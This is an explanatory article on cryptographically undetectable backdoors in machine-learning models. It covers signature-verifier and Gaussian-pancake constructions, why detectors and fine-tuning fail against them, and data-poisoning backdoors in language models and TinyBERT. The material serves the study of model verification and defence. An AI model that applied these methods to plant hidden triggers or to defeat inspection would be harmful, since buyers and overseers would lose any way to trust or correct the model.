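# Provably undetectable backdoors in neural networks and the limits of verifying that a model is clean

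## What a backdoor is and what makes one undetectable

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a planted property that lets anyone who holds a secret, called the backdoor key, control the model's output on inputs of their choosing. On other inputs the model behaves normally. A trigger is an input, or a change to an input, that activates the backdoor. For years, researchers published attacks, then detectors that caught them, then new attacks that evaded those detectors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) broke this cycle by proving that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors evade every efficient detector, including ones not yet written. Most of the definitions below come from that paper.

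In their example, a bank pays an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and desired loan amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The bank withholds some labelled applications from Snoogle, runs the classifier on them and counts the mistakes. Even if the accuracy is as good as Snoogle promised, Snoogle may have built the classifier so that a tiny edit to any application, say to the last digits of the amount, produces an approval. Snoogle can then sell customers the right edit as a "profile-cleaning" service.

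The accuracy test misses the backdoor because triggers are so rare among ordinary applications. If they make up a fraction $p$ of the applications the bank ordinarily gets, a test on $k$ random applications contains at least one trigger with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, or roughly $kp$ when that number is small. For illustration, if the test uses ten thousand applications and one application in a trillion contains a trigger, the chance of including any trigger is about one in a hundred million. Even if one did appear, it would be hard to notice, because a classifier that is right 98% of the time makes about 200 mistakes in the same test, and one more wrong approval would look like the others. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the closing report of a US intelligence research programme on the problem, likewise describes planted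 backdoors as dormant during normal testing.

The bank could also search for small edits to an input that flip the model's answer, or hire an expert to examine the weights. Whether either check would help depends on what "undetectable" means.

### Training algorithms and backdoors

An honest seller produces a classifier with a training algorithm, **Train**. This randomised procedure draws labelled examples from a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and returns a classifier $h$ that maps each input $x$ to $+1$ or $-1$. It runs in time polynomial in a size parameter $n$, which can be thought of as the dimension of the problem or the number of examples, and which also sets the level of security. Because Train makes random choices, two runs on the same data will usually give different classifiers, so Train defines a distribution of models.

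A backdoor is a pair of efficient procedures, **(Backdoor, Activate)**. Backdoor is what the dishonest seller runs in place of Train. It draws on the same data and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a backdoor key $\mathsf{bk}$. Activate takes an input $x$ and the key and returns a new input $x'$ such that

$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \|x-x'\| \le \gamma .$$

The bound $\gamma$ limits how far Activate may move the input. Without it the definition would be trivial to satisfy, because Activate could replace the application with a millionaire's. The definition also specifies the norm used to measure the change, such as the number of entries changed or the Euclidean distance. Formally, the flip only has to work on a specified set of inputs, though a seller like Snoogle wants it to work on all of them. For models that output a number between $-1$ and $1$, Activate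 also takes a target value, $+1$ or $-1$, and the output must be within a tolerance $\beta$ of that target.

The conditions above do not require the backdoor to be hidden. A classifier could satisfy all of them even if its source code contained the comment "approve if the amount ends in 7319".

### Indistinguishability

The hiding part comes from cryptography, and a guessing game is the easiest way into it. Someone tosses a fair coin, runs either Train or Backdoor depending on the result, and passes the model (without the key) to an inspector $A$, who outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The inspector's advantage is

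$$\bigl|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\bigr| .$$

An inspector who flags 56% of backdoored models and 44% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.12 and wins the game 56% of the time. An inspector who flags every model catches every backdoor and has an advantage of zero. The figure of 0.12 comes from a real test: Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, ran three published detectors against image classifiers they had backdoored, and 0.12 was the mean advantage. (Conventions differ. Kalai (2025), in *Lecture 2*, of an MIT cryptography course, defines advantage as the success probability minus one half, which would turn the same result into 0.06.)

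Two distributions of models are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient inspector has only a negligible advantage in telling them apart. An advantage is negligible if, for any polynomial $p$, it drops below $1/p(n)$ once $n$ is large enough. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible but $1/n^2$ is not. At $n=100$, the first is about $10^{-30}$ and the second is $10^{-4}$. The definition rules out advantages like $1/n^2$ because an inspector can build on them by examining many models from the same source. With an advantage of $1/n^2$, the inspector needs on the order of $n^4$ models to identify the source, which is still a polynomial number. With an advantage of $2^{-n}$, it needs around $4^n$ models.

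The definition covers all efficient algorithms, including one whose author has read the full code of Backdoor and lacks only the key and the random choices of that particular run. Low scores for three detectors are therefore only suggestive evidence that a backdoor is undetectable, because a fourth might do better. The definition describes what happens as $n$ grows, so it doesn't give the time needed to inspect a particular network, which requires a separate calculation.

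Undetectability is restricted to efficient inspectors because one with unlimited time could often try every possible key. A hardness assumption is an unproved statement that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem. Cryptographers have to rely on such assumptions because, as Kalai explains for encryption, an unconditional proof of security would also prove that P ≠ NP. The mildest common assumption is that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert them on a random input, except with negligible probability.

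### What the inspector gets to see

A backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for any data distribution, the models from Backdoor and the models from Train are indistinguishable. Goldwasser and colleagues split this into several grades according to the inspector's access. (Much of the security literature uses "black-box" and "white-box" for what the attacker can see. Here they describe the inspector.)

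*Black-box undetectability* holds when no efficient inspector who can only submit inputs and read outputs has more than a negligible advantage. The inspector may choose each input based on earlier outputs, so this definition already covers the bank's search for suspicious small edits and any other test that uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs.

*White-box undetectability* is the same condition for an inspector who has the model's complete description, including its architecture and every weight. In the 2022 results, the inspector also sees the training data. This condition is strictly stronger than black-box undetectability. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that anyone who has the weights can run the model, so a white-box inspector can make every black-box check and also examine the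 model's internals. A black-box undetectable backdoor may still be detectable by a white-box inspector, because a model can give no sign of the backdoor on any feasible query even though the mechanism is visible in its code. Constructions of both kinds exist, and Collins and colleagues implemented a white-box one with the common Python libraries numpy and scipy.

A much weaker grade, *statistic-access undetectability*, applies to an inspector who learns only averages over the data distribution, such as the expected error. The bank's accuracy test is this kind of inspection. Any undetectable backdoor will pass it, because if Train reliably gave accurate classifiers and Backdoor didn't, measuring accuracy would tell the two apart. A good score on held-out data is therefore no evidence against an undetectable backdoor.

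### Undetectable relative to what?

The definition of undetectability makes no sense without the phrase "with respect to Train", because undetectability is a relation between two distributions of models, not a property of a single weight file.

Inspecting a function is not always enough to tell whether it is backdoored, because the answer can depend on which function the honest process would have produced. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with functions on $n$-bit strings that output 1 on exactly one string and 0 on all the rest. Let $f$ output 1 on the string $a$, and let $g$ output 1 on a different string $b$. The two functions disagree on only two of the $2^n$ possible inputs. We could equally well describe $g$ as a backdoored version of $f$ or $f$ as a backdoored version of $g$, so changing $f$ into $g$ could be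 either planting a backdoor or removing one.

The distribution a model's weights come from is easy to state for a textbook algorithm, since anyone can write down what Train does and where its randomness enters, but nobody can state it for a model downloaded from a public repository. Choudhary and colleagues therefore build a reference distribution. They add carefully scaled random noise to some of the original weights and prove that, under a condition on the classifier's margins, the noisy versions all compute the same function as the original. A detector that passes the original as clean should pass the noisy versions too. They also prove, under a hardness assumption, that no efficient detector can distinguish the noisy versions from the backdoored ones.

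That seems a fair way to set up the problem, but it limits what the guarantee covers. An inspector who checks only whether the weights came unaltered out of an ordinary training run could reject both the noisy models and the backdoored ones without contradicting the theorem. In general, a proof of undetectability has little bearing on the models people buy if nobody would use Train, its "clean" procedure.

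### Non-replicability

Suppose a hundred of Snoogle's customers pay for profile-cleaning and then compare their applications before and after. Can they now clean a friend's application for free?

A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs doesn't help someone without the key produce new ones. The formal definition compares two attackers who lack the key. One has the model and can request triggered versions of polynomially many inputs of its choice, while the other has only the model. Each tries to find two inputs within distance $\gamma$ of each other that the model classifies differently. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker of the first kind, there is an efficient attacker of the second kind whose probability of success is at most negligibly lower.

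Requiring the first attacker to fail would be too strict, because the model may have ordinary weaknesses that anyone can find, and then no backdoor could meet the requirement. The attacker also may not submit a trigger it has already received. Otherwise it could pair an old trigger with a slightly different neighbour and count the result as a new discovery.

Non-replicability and undetectability are separate properties. The white-box undetectable backdoors in the 2022 paper are easy to replicate: anyone who sees one input before and after it is modified to trigger the backdoor can modify any other input to do the same. The paper's non-replicable backdoor is undetectable only to black-box inspectors. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

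### How a planted backdoor differs from a natural adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misclassify it. Ordinary classifiers are vulnerable to them even when nobody has planted a backdoor. An input altered by a backdoor trigger that flips a correct answer is also an adversarial example, so a sceptic might ask what the backdoor adds.

A planted backdoor can change a classifier's output with a smaller perturbation than high-dimensional geometry alone would lead us to expect. A random input with $d$ coordinates tends to lie within a distance of order $\sqrt d$ of the classifier's decision boundary. The planted perturbations in the 2022 paper have size about $d^{\varepsilon}$, where the attacker chooses a small $\varepsilon$. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 1/4$, and ignoring constants, the planted perturbation has size 10, while the geometric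 bound is 100.

Suppose a version of Train guarantees that its classifiers have no adversarial examples. If that procedure has an undetectable backdoor, then there are classifiers that no efficient test can distinguish from its output but that have an adversarial example next to every input. So no efficient test could certify a classifier as robust by examining it. Proof that the seller ran the prescribed training steps wouldn't establish robustness either if the seller could have tampered with the random numbers used in them.

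Anyone may find a natural adversarial example, but only the key holder is supposed to be able to produce a backdoor's triggers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, observe that the 2022 paper does not address whether an outsider could find equally good adversarial examples without the key, and that for one of its white-box constructions an outsider can efficiently do better than the key holder. (They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with spotting this.) That backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner no special power. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore define a backdoor as meaningful only if the key holder does better than any efficient outsider can.

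In practice, planted and natural backdoors are also hard to distinguish. Reese and colleagues found that models often learn "natural trojans" from shortcuts in the training data, such as always associating cows with grass, and that an attacker might exploit these much like planted triggers. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) reports a search for natural backdoors in language models for code, using a method that works backwards from a model to a trigger. People use the same kind of method to look for planted backdoors. A scan that finds a working trigger therefore shows that the model is exploitable, but not whether anyone planted the trigger.

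Finally, many deliberately planted backdoors are not cryptographic in the sense used here. In the experimental literature on language models, attackers usually rely on data poisoning, which means adding mislabelled examples to the training set. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if the secret enters only through those labels, the attacker can't hide the trigger rule from a white-box defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used. A training run that installs the rule from labelled examples has, in effect, learned the rule from them, so the defender can repeat the run on their own examples and recover the rule from the resulting model. A rule too hard to learn can't be installed this way. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rates both rose when the secret was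 easy to learn and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

Kaneko's theorem assumes the labelled triggers are available, but a defender may have trouble collecting them. It also doesn't rule out attacks by someone who controls the training randomness or writes the weights directly, because that attacker doesn't have to pass the secret through the labels.

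## Backdoors made from digital signatures

An attacker who writes a network's weights directly, instead of poisoning its training labels, can add a component that checks each input for a secret pattern and controls the output when it finds one. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that this works for any classifier and doesn't require the training data. The attacker uses cryptography to choose a pattern that they can add to any input with a small change. Nobody should produce the pattern by accident or be able to reuse it after seeing it once.

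### A checksum backdoor

The warm-up example uses a checksum. The attacker divides the input's coordinates into $n$ blocks and picks a secret string $v$ of $n$ random bits, one per block. Each coordinate counts as 1 if it is nonnegative and as 0 otherwise. An input passes if the parity of the bits in every block (their sum modulo 2) equals that block's secret bit. When an input passes, the backdoored network outputs the sign of one designated coordinate. Otherwise it outputs what the original network would.

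For example, suppose there are six coordinates in three blocks of two, with $v=(1,0,1)$, and the input is $(2,-1,-3,-5,4,1)$. Its bits are 1,0 then 0,0 then 1,1, so the parities are 1, 0 and 0, and only the third block fails to match $v$. Changing the 4 to $-4$ fixes it. If the first coordinate is the designated one, the output is now $+1$, because 2 is positive. An attacker who wants an output of $-1$ also changes the 2 to $-2$, which breaks the first block, and then repairs the block by changing the second coordinate from $-1$ to 1, for a total of three sign changes. In general, for $n$ blocks, the attacker needs at most one sign change per block plus one for the designated coordinate, or $n+1$, and no coordinate changes in magnitude.

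Each block in the toy case has four possible sign patterns, two of which have the right parity. So $2\times2\times2=8$ of the 64 patterns pass, and with $n$ blocks the fraction is $2^{-n}$. The lemma in the paper fixes the input and draws $v$ at random, which gives the same fraction and also covers test data that look nothing like random signs. Goldwasser and colleagues have in mind an $n$ of around 2048, with many more input coordinates.

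Even in this simple version, an inspector who can only query the network is very unlikely to find the backdoor with a realistic number of queries. Until a query passes, the answers reveal nothing about $v$, so $q$ queries find a trigger with probability at most $q\cdot 2^{-n}$. But $v$ is stored in the network, so anyone who reads the weights can find it and use the backdoor. Triggered inputs also reveal $v$, and someone who knows the blocks needs only one, because its parities are $v$.

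### What a signature scheme guarantees

A digital signature scheme lets people check a signature without giving them enough information to produce one. The scheme has three algorithms. Gen creates a secret signing key $\mathsf{sk}$ and a public verification key $\mathsf{vk}$. Sign uses $\mathsf{sk}$ to compute a signature $\sigma$ for a message $m$. Verify takes $\mathsf{vk}$, $m$ and $\sigma$, and accepts or rejects. According to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, in 1988 Goldwasser and two colleagues developed the first scheme with a rigorous security proof.

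In the security definition, a forger knows $\mathsf{vk}$ and may request signatures on polynomially many messages of its choice. It wins if it outputs a pair $(m^*,\sigma^*)$ that Verify accepts and that it did not get from the signer. The scheme is *strongly unforgeable* if every efficient forger wins with only negligible probability. "Strongly" means that even a new signature on an already signed message counts as a forgery. Such schemes exist if one-way functions do, so the backdoor below needs only the weakest of the common cryptographic assumptions.

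### The construction

Goldwasser and colleagues treat an input as three parts, $x=(w,y,\sigma)$. The last part has room for an $n$-bit signature, $y$ is a single bit, and $w$ is everything else. Given any model $h$, the backdoored model is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if Verify}(\mathsf{vk},(w,y),\sigma)\text{ accepts}\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The backdoor key is $\mathsf{sk}$. To make the model output $+1$ on an input, the key holder sets $y=0$, signs $(w,y)$ and writes the signature into the last $n$ bits. To get $-1$, the holder sets $y=1$ instead. At most $n+1$ bits change, so if the inputs are made of zeros and ones, the Euclidean distance between the original and changed inputs is at most $\sqrt{n+1}$.

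The signature has to cover $y$, the bit that selects the output, as well as $w$. In *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, van Harskamp (2025) explains that otherwise anyone who saw one triggered input could flip $y$ to create another.

The input also needs enough room to hide a signature. Ed25519, a common signature scheme, produces 512-bit signatures, which fit easily in a photograph. A loan form with five short fields has far fewer than 512 bits that a customer could change without anyone noticing, so Snoogle's trick with the last digits of the amount would not work with these signatures.

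### Why testing cannot find it

The models $\tilde h$ and $h$ give identical answers on every input without a valid signature. An efficient inspector's advantage in telling them apart by queries therefore can't exceed the probability that at least one query contains a valid signature.

An inspector that can distinguish the backdoored model from the clean model $h$ could be used to forge signatures. Someone who knows only $\mathsf{vk}$ can train $h$, attach the verifier, run the inspector on the result and apply Verify to each query it makes. The first query to pass contains a forged signature, obtained without any request to the signer. Strong unforgeability makes the probability of such a query negligible, so the inspector's advantage in distinguishing the two models is also negligible, and the backdoor is black-box undetectable.

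The argument proves more than the definition requires, because even someone with the complete code of both models can't efficiently find an input on which they differ. Any such input would contain a forged signature. Using the weights to search for triggers therefore fails, just as random testing does. If $h$ has no adversarial examples, nobody without the signing key can efficiently find one for $\tilde h$.

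### Why seeing triggers does not help

To break non-replicability, an attacker who has seen triggered inputs must find a new pair of nearby inputs that $\tilde h$ classifies differently, without reusing a trigger. If either input contains a valid signature, the attacker has produced a message-signature pair that it never received, which is a forgery. The proof needs *strong* unforgeability because the attacker might have kept the message and altered only the signature.

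If neither input contains a valid signature, the attacker has found an ordinary adversarial example of $h$. The proof shows that the attacker could have found it without the triggers. An outsider who has only $\tilde h$ generates a fresh pair of keys and swaps the new verification key into the model. The outsider knows the new signing key, so they can answer all of the attacker's requests for triggered inputs. The pair of inputs the attacker finds doesn't depend on any signature, so it also works on the original model, except with negligible probability.

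Snoogle's hundred customers gain nothing by pooling their applications, because each signature covers the rest of its own application and is not valid in another customer's.

### Inputs that are not bits

The proofs assume inputs made of zeros and ones. For real-valued inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest reading each bit from the sign of a coordinate. This is safe if the network has exact threshold units, which jump from 0 to 1. Most modern networks instead use ReLU units, which compute $\max(z,0)$, and networks built from these are continuous, so they can't jump.

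In a talk titled *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Shamir gives a small example of what can go wrong. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+x_3-1)$ equals 1 on the bits 101 and 0 on the other seven combinations. With $n$ bits instead of three, finding the special combination takes on the order of $2^n$ binary queries but only $n$ real-valued ones. For three bits, the queries $(3.5,\,0.5,\,0.5)$, $(0.5,\,3.5,\,0.5)$ and $(0.5,\,0.5,\,3.5)$ give positive, zero and positive outputs, which correspond to the bits 101.

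Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) used non-binary inputs to recover the secret key from a straightforward neural implementation of the AES-128 cipher, with a 100% success rate. A signature verifier contains no secret key to steal, but Shamir points out that even if no one can forge a binary signature, the network might still accept a forged real-valued one. A constant number of extra layers prevents this by rounding the inputs and forcing the verifier's output to zero whenever a coordinate is too close to halfway between the two bit values. Anyone who finds a real-valued forgery can then also find a binary one, so the signature scheme's original guarantee covers real-valued inputs too.

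### What a reader of the weights can see

In the simplest version, the verifier is a separate piece of code beside the network, so an inspector who opens the file will see it. The inspector can't use the backdoor, because the file contains only the verification key $\mathsf{vk}$, not the signing key. But they can delete the verifier and keep the classifier.

Goldwasser and colleagues made the verifier look more like a network. For a signature scheme based on lattice problems, checking a signature means checking several linear equations modulo a number $q$, and sine units can handle the modular arithmetic. The verifier fits into four layers, so attaching it to a network that already has at least four adds no depth. They could not prove that someone reading the weights would miss the verifier. Two other ways to hide a backdoor, obfuscating the verifier and planting the backdoor in the network's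 initial random weights, need different proofs.

### Persistence under further training

A buyer who can't detect a backdoor might still try to remove it by training the model further. Gradient descent replaces the weights $\mathbf w$ with $\mathbf w-\eta\nabla\ell(\mathbf w)$, where $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta$ the step size. Goldwasser and colleagues call a network *persistent* for a loss if this gradient is zero. The first step then leaves the weights unchanged, so every later step does too.

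"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that any network can be converted into one that computes the same function and is persistent for every loss. The new network consists of three copies of the old one, side by side, and a final unit that takes a majority vote. This unit outputs 1 if the three votes, each 0 or 1, add up to at least 3/2.

A partial derivative measures what happens when one weight changes and all the others stay fixed. Changing a weight inside one copy can flip at most that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. Even a fairly large change to a weight in the final unit leaves the output the same, because the copies always agree, so the votes add up to 0 or 3, and any threshold strictly between those gives the same answer. Every partial derivative of the output is therefore zero on every input, and by the chain rule so is the gradient of any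 loss computed from the output.

The theorem is a weaker obstacle to real fine-tuning than it sounds. It requires each vote to be exactly zero or one, and networks built from threshold units already have zero gradients almost everywhere, which is why people don't train them by plain gradient descent. Changing weights in two copies at once can alter the output, so the theorem doesn't cover pruning, adding noise to the weights, or training through a smooth approximation of the vote. The buyer would also notice that the training loss never changes. The theorem does refute the general claim that enough gradient descent will clean any network.

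An informal remark in the same paper, that fine-tuning can leave the backdoor intact, seems more worrying in practice. Ordinary data never contain a valid signature, so the verifier always outputs "reject" during fine-tuning. If its last unit is a ReLU or a threshold, that unit sits on the flat part of its curve and passes no gradient back to the weights behind it. The classifier then learns normally while the verifier stays the same. The buyer also can't train against the triggers, because making one would require forging a signature.

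Backdoors learned from poisoned data have no such protection, and their fate depends on the training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes a single fine-tuning step with the approximation

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta-\eta G)\approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)-\eta\,\langle G,G_{\text{bd}}\rangle .$$

Here $L_{\text{bd}}$ is low when the backdoor works well, $G$ is the gradient from the harmless training data, and $G_{\text{bd}}$ is the gradient of $L_{\text{bd}}$. Harmless training strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and weakens it if they point in opposing directions.

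Fine-tuning weakens backdoors to widely varying degrees, in both theory and experiment. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that fine-tuning on clean data brings a poisoned model within any distance $\varepsilon$ of the clean optimum, in a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. But the proof assumes a strongly convex loss, whose gradient is zero only at its single minimum, and the losses of deep networks aren't strongly convex. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), an attack using triggers selected for their gradient alignment kept 99–100% of its effect through two kinds of fine-tuning. Its success rate fell to 67% when one 1.5-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned only on coding and mathematics, with no clean data from the original task.

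Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether backdoors hidden in the initial random weights persist, and Collins and colleagues did not test this in their implementation.

### Implementations

Van Harskamp's thesis put signature backdoors into a version of TinyBERT, a small language model, that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. With an ordinary RSA signature, a test batch took 0.46 seconds, against 0.49 for the clean model, so the verifier added no measurable time. The thesis also describes a better-disguised version that builds both the verifier and the hash function it needs as networks. This version took 3.24 seconds, 2.22 of them in the hash function. The definition of black-box undetectability covers only outputs, so an inspector who also timed the model could have detected this version more reliably than the theorem allows. The triggers are also conspicuous, since the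 RSA version appends 256 hexadecimal characters to the text.

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) applied the idea to images. They attached a signature verifier to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and tested it on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger images in a thousand classes). The attacker hides a message and its signature in the least significant bits of chosen pixels, where people can't see them. When the signature is valid, the verifier replaces the classifier's answer with a wrong class.

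They also tried three protective uses. In watermarking, an owner proves a model is theirs by showing that, when given valid signatures, it assigns prearranged wrong labels to 100 trigger images. In user authentication, the model returns useless answers to anyone without a valid key. In leak tracing, each of 100 simulated users gets a copy with its own list of trigger labels. The accuracy results, in percent, were as follows.

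| Use | Accuracy measured on | CIFAR-10, invalid / valid | ImageNet, invalid / valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | test images | 92.29 / 0.80 | 80.11 / 1.03 |
| Watermark | trigger images | 14.00 / 100 | 0.00 / 100 |
| Authentication | test images | 9.91 / 92.26 | 0.09 / 80.11 |
| Leak tracing | trigger images, another user's labels / own labels | 10.04 / 100 | 0.10 / 100 |

The clean classifiers scored 92.26% and 80.11% on the test images, so the attack did not reduce accuracy in ordinary use. In leak tracing, no copy matched more than 23% of another user's labels on CIFAR-10 or 2% on ImageNet, so there is little doubt about whose copy leaked.

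The attack is fragile and can be slow. One wrong pixel is enough to stop the trigger from working, and Ngo and colleagues assume that the attacker's image reaches the model unprocessed. Signatures from Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, are 2,420 bytes long, too large for a CIFAR-10 image. On ImageNet, extracting and checking one took up to 25.8 times as long as ordinary classification by ResNet-18, though the relative slowdown was smaller for larger networks. Ngo and colleagues measured this on triggered images, but the model has to extract the bits before it can check the signature, so clean images should be delayed about as much.

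The attack also seems to lose non-replicability, because the signed message consists of a text chosen by the attacker and the image's true label, not the image itself. Anyone who obtained one triggered image could apparently copy the relevant bits into another and set off the backdoor there. The 2022 construction avoids this by signing all the rest of the input.

The protective uses work only if people can query the model but not inspect or alter its internals, and Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that their schemes require this black-box access. They prove that the watermark survives any change to the classifier, because the verifier is a separate block that fine-tuning doesn't touch. But the thief in their watermarking scenario may have the model's files, and could then remove that block. They also note that the watermark does not protect against someone who trains a copy on the model's answers.

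## Backdoors hidden in random first-layer weights

A signature verifier is an extra component, so an inspector who reads the weights can find it and remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that adds no component. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers in the network's first layer. If certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient inspector can distinguish the result from a clean network, even with access to every weight and all the training data.

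### Learning with random Fourier features

Training usually adjusts every layer of a neural network. In the method of random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007, the first layer is random and stays fixed, and only the output layer learns. For inputs $x$ with $d$ coordinates, the trainer draws $m$ weight vectors $g_1,\dots,g_m$, whose entries are independent standard normal numbers, and $m$ offsets $b_1,\dots,b_m$, each uniform between 0 and 1. Each pair gives one feature,

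$$\phi_i(x)=\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr),$$

where $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The trainer then finds output weights $w_i$ that separate the two classes, and the classifier is

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\,\phi_i(x)\Bigr).$$

Finding the $w_i$ is a linear problem with fast algorithms. With enough features (for a fixed accuracy, the number needed grows slightly faster than linearly in $d$), the classifier approximates a slower method that compares each input with the training examples by distance.

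The phase of a feature is $\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i$. The backdoor depends on the fact that only the fractional part of the phase matters, because cosine repeats every time the phase goes up by 1.

### Flipping every feature at once

Suppose the attacker has a secret vector $\omega$ whose inner product with every $g_i$ is a half-integer, such as $-2.5$, $0.5$ or $7.5$. Adding $\omega$ to the input raises the phase by $n+\tfrac12$ for some whole number $n$, and

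$$\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+\omega\rangle+b_i)\bigr)=\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)+2\pi n+\pi\bigr)=-\phi_i(x).$$

The $2\pi n$ is $n$ full turns, so it doesn't change the cosine. The remaining $\pi$ is a half turn, which reverses the cosine's sign.

A feature with phase 0.1 has value $\cos(0.2\pi)=0.81$. If its weight vector has inner product 7.5 with $\omega$, adding $\omega$ to the input changes the phase to 7.6, which is equivalent to 0.6, and the value becomes $\cos(1.2\pi)=-0.81$. A second feature, with phase 0.3 and inner product $-2.5$, goes from $-0.31$ to $0.31$. If the output weights are 0.6 and 0.8, the weighted sum changes from $0.6\times0.81-0.8\times0.31=0.24$ to $-0.24$, so the classifier's output changes from $+1$ to $-1$.

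The same thing happens with any number of features and any output weights, because negating every term of a sum negates the sum. The attacker can therefore choose $\omega$ before seeing any data and leave the output layer to whatever algorithm the client prefers. Even an algorithm that produces provably robust linear classifiers doesn't help, because its guarantee covers only small changes to the features, and adding $\omega$ negates every feature.

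It matters that the formula has no constant term. If the output layer added 0.5 to every total, the example would go from 0.74 to 0.26 and the answer would stay the same.

The backdoor key is $\omega$, and Activate adds it to the input. This reverses the classifier's answer instead of setting it to a chosen value, so a loan applicant whom the bank would otherwise approve would be rejected after using the backdoor.

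### Gaussian pancakes

The attacker now needs weight vectors that have half-integer inner products with $\omega$ but look like ordinary normal draws. The attacker can draw normal vectors and keep only those whose inner product with $\omega$ is very close to a half-integer. These vectors lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to $\omega$, which is why researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". If $\omega$ has length 20, the layers are $1/20$ of a standard deviation apart, and about 80 of them cover the central 95% of the bell curve. In every direction perpendicular to $\omega$, the vectors are exactly normal.

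The evidence that this pattern is hard to see comes from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), defined by Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*. A solver receives many pairs $(g,z)$, where each $g$ is a normal vector. Either every $z$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, or there is a fixed secret $\omega$ and

$$z=\langle g,\omega\rangle+e \pmod 1,$$

where $e$ is a little normal noise and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver has to decide which.

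Anyone who can recognise pancakes can solve CLWE by keeping only the pairs with $z$ near $\tfrac12$ and looking at their vectors $g$. If the $z$ values are pure noise, the selected vectors remain normally distributed. If there is a secret, they form pancakes. Bruna and colleagues prove that this filtering is efficient. They select values near 0, which puts the pancakes at integers. Goldwasser and colleagues select values near $\tfrac12$ because they need the pancakes at half-integers.

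An attacker who knows $\omega$ can sample the pancakes without throwing any vectors away. Collins and colleagues, who implemented this backdoor, derived an exact sampling formula by completing the square in the pancakes' density. This rewrites the density as a row of narrow bell curves, so a program can pick one at random and then pick a point within it. Their implementation contains no code that looks for a trigger. It demonstrates that the backdoor works, but it doesn't include the proof that CLWE is hard, so the claim that nobody can detect the backdoor still rests on the theory.

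### From a detector to a lattice algorithm

Suppose an efficient detector could read all of a network's weights and distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones with a noticeable advantage. Someone with this detector receives $m$ vectors without knowing whether they were drawn from the normal distribution or the pancake distribution. They install the vectors as a first layer, draw the offsets, train the output layer on the usual data, and run the detector on the finished network.

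This procedure is exactly Train if the vectors were normal and exactly Backdoor if they were pancakes. The detector's answer therefore distinguishes pancakes from normal vectors with the same advantage it has on networks. The owner doesn't need to know $\omega$. The output weights can't reveal the backdoor either, because the same algorithm computes them from the vectors and the data in both cases.

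So a detector would solve CLWE, and a CLWE solver would in turn solve problems about lattices. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors, like the points of a slanted grid in $n$ dimensions. Two lattice problems matter here:

- **GapSVP**: decide whether the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice is shorter than a given length or at least $\alpha$ times that length, where $\alpha$ is a polynomial in $n$.
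- **SIVP**: find $n$ linearly independent lattice vectors that are all within a factor $\alpha$ of as short as possible.

Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for both, provided that $\omega$ has length at least $2\sqrt n$ and the noise isn't too small. The quantum algorithm would work on every lattice, even though the CLWE algorithm only has to solve random instances.

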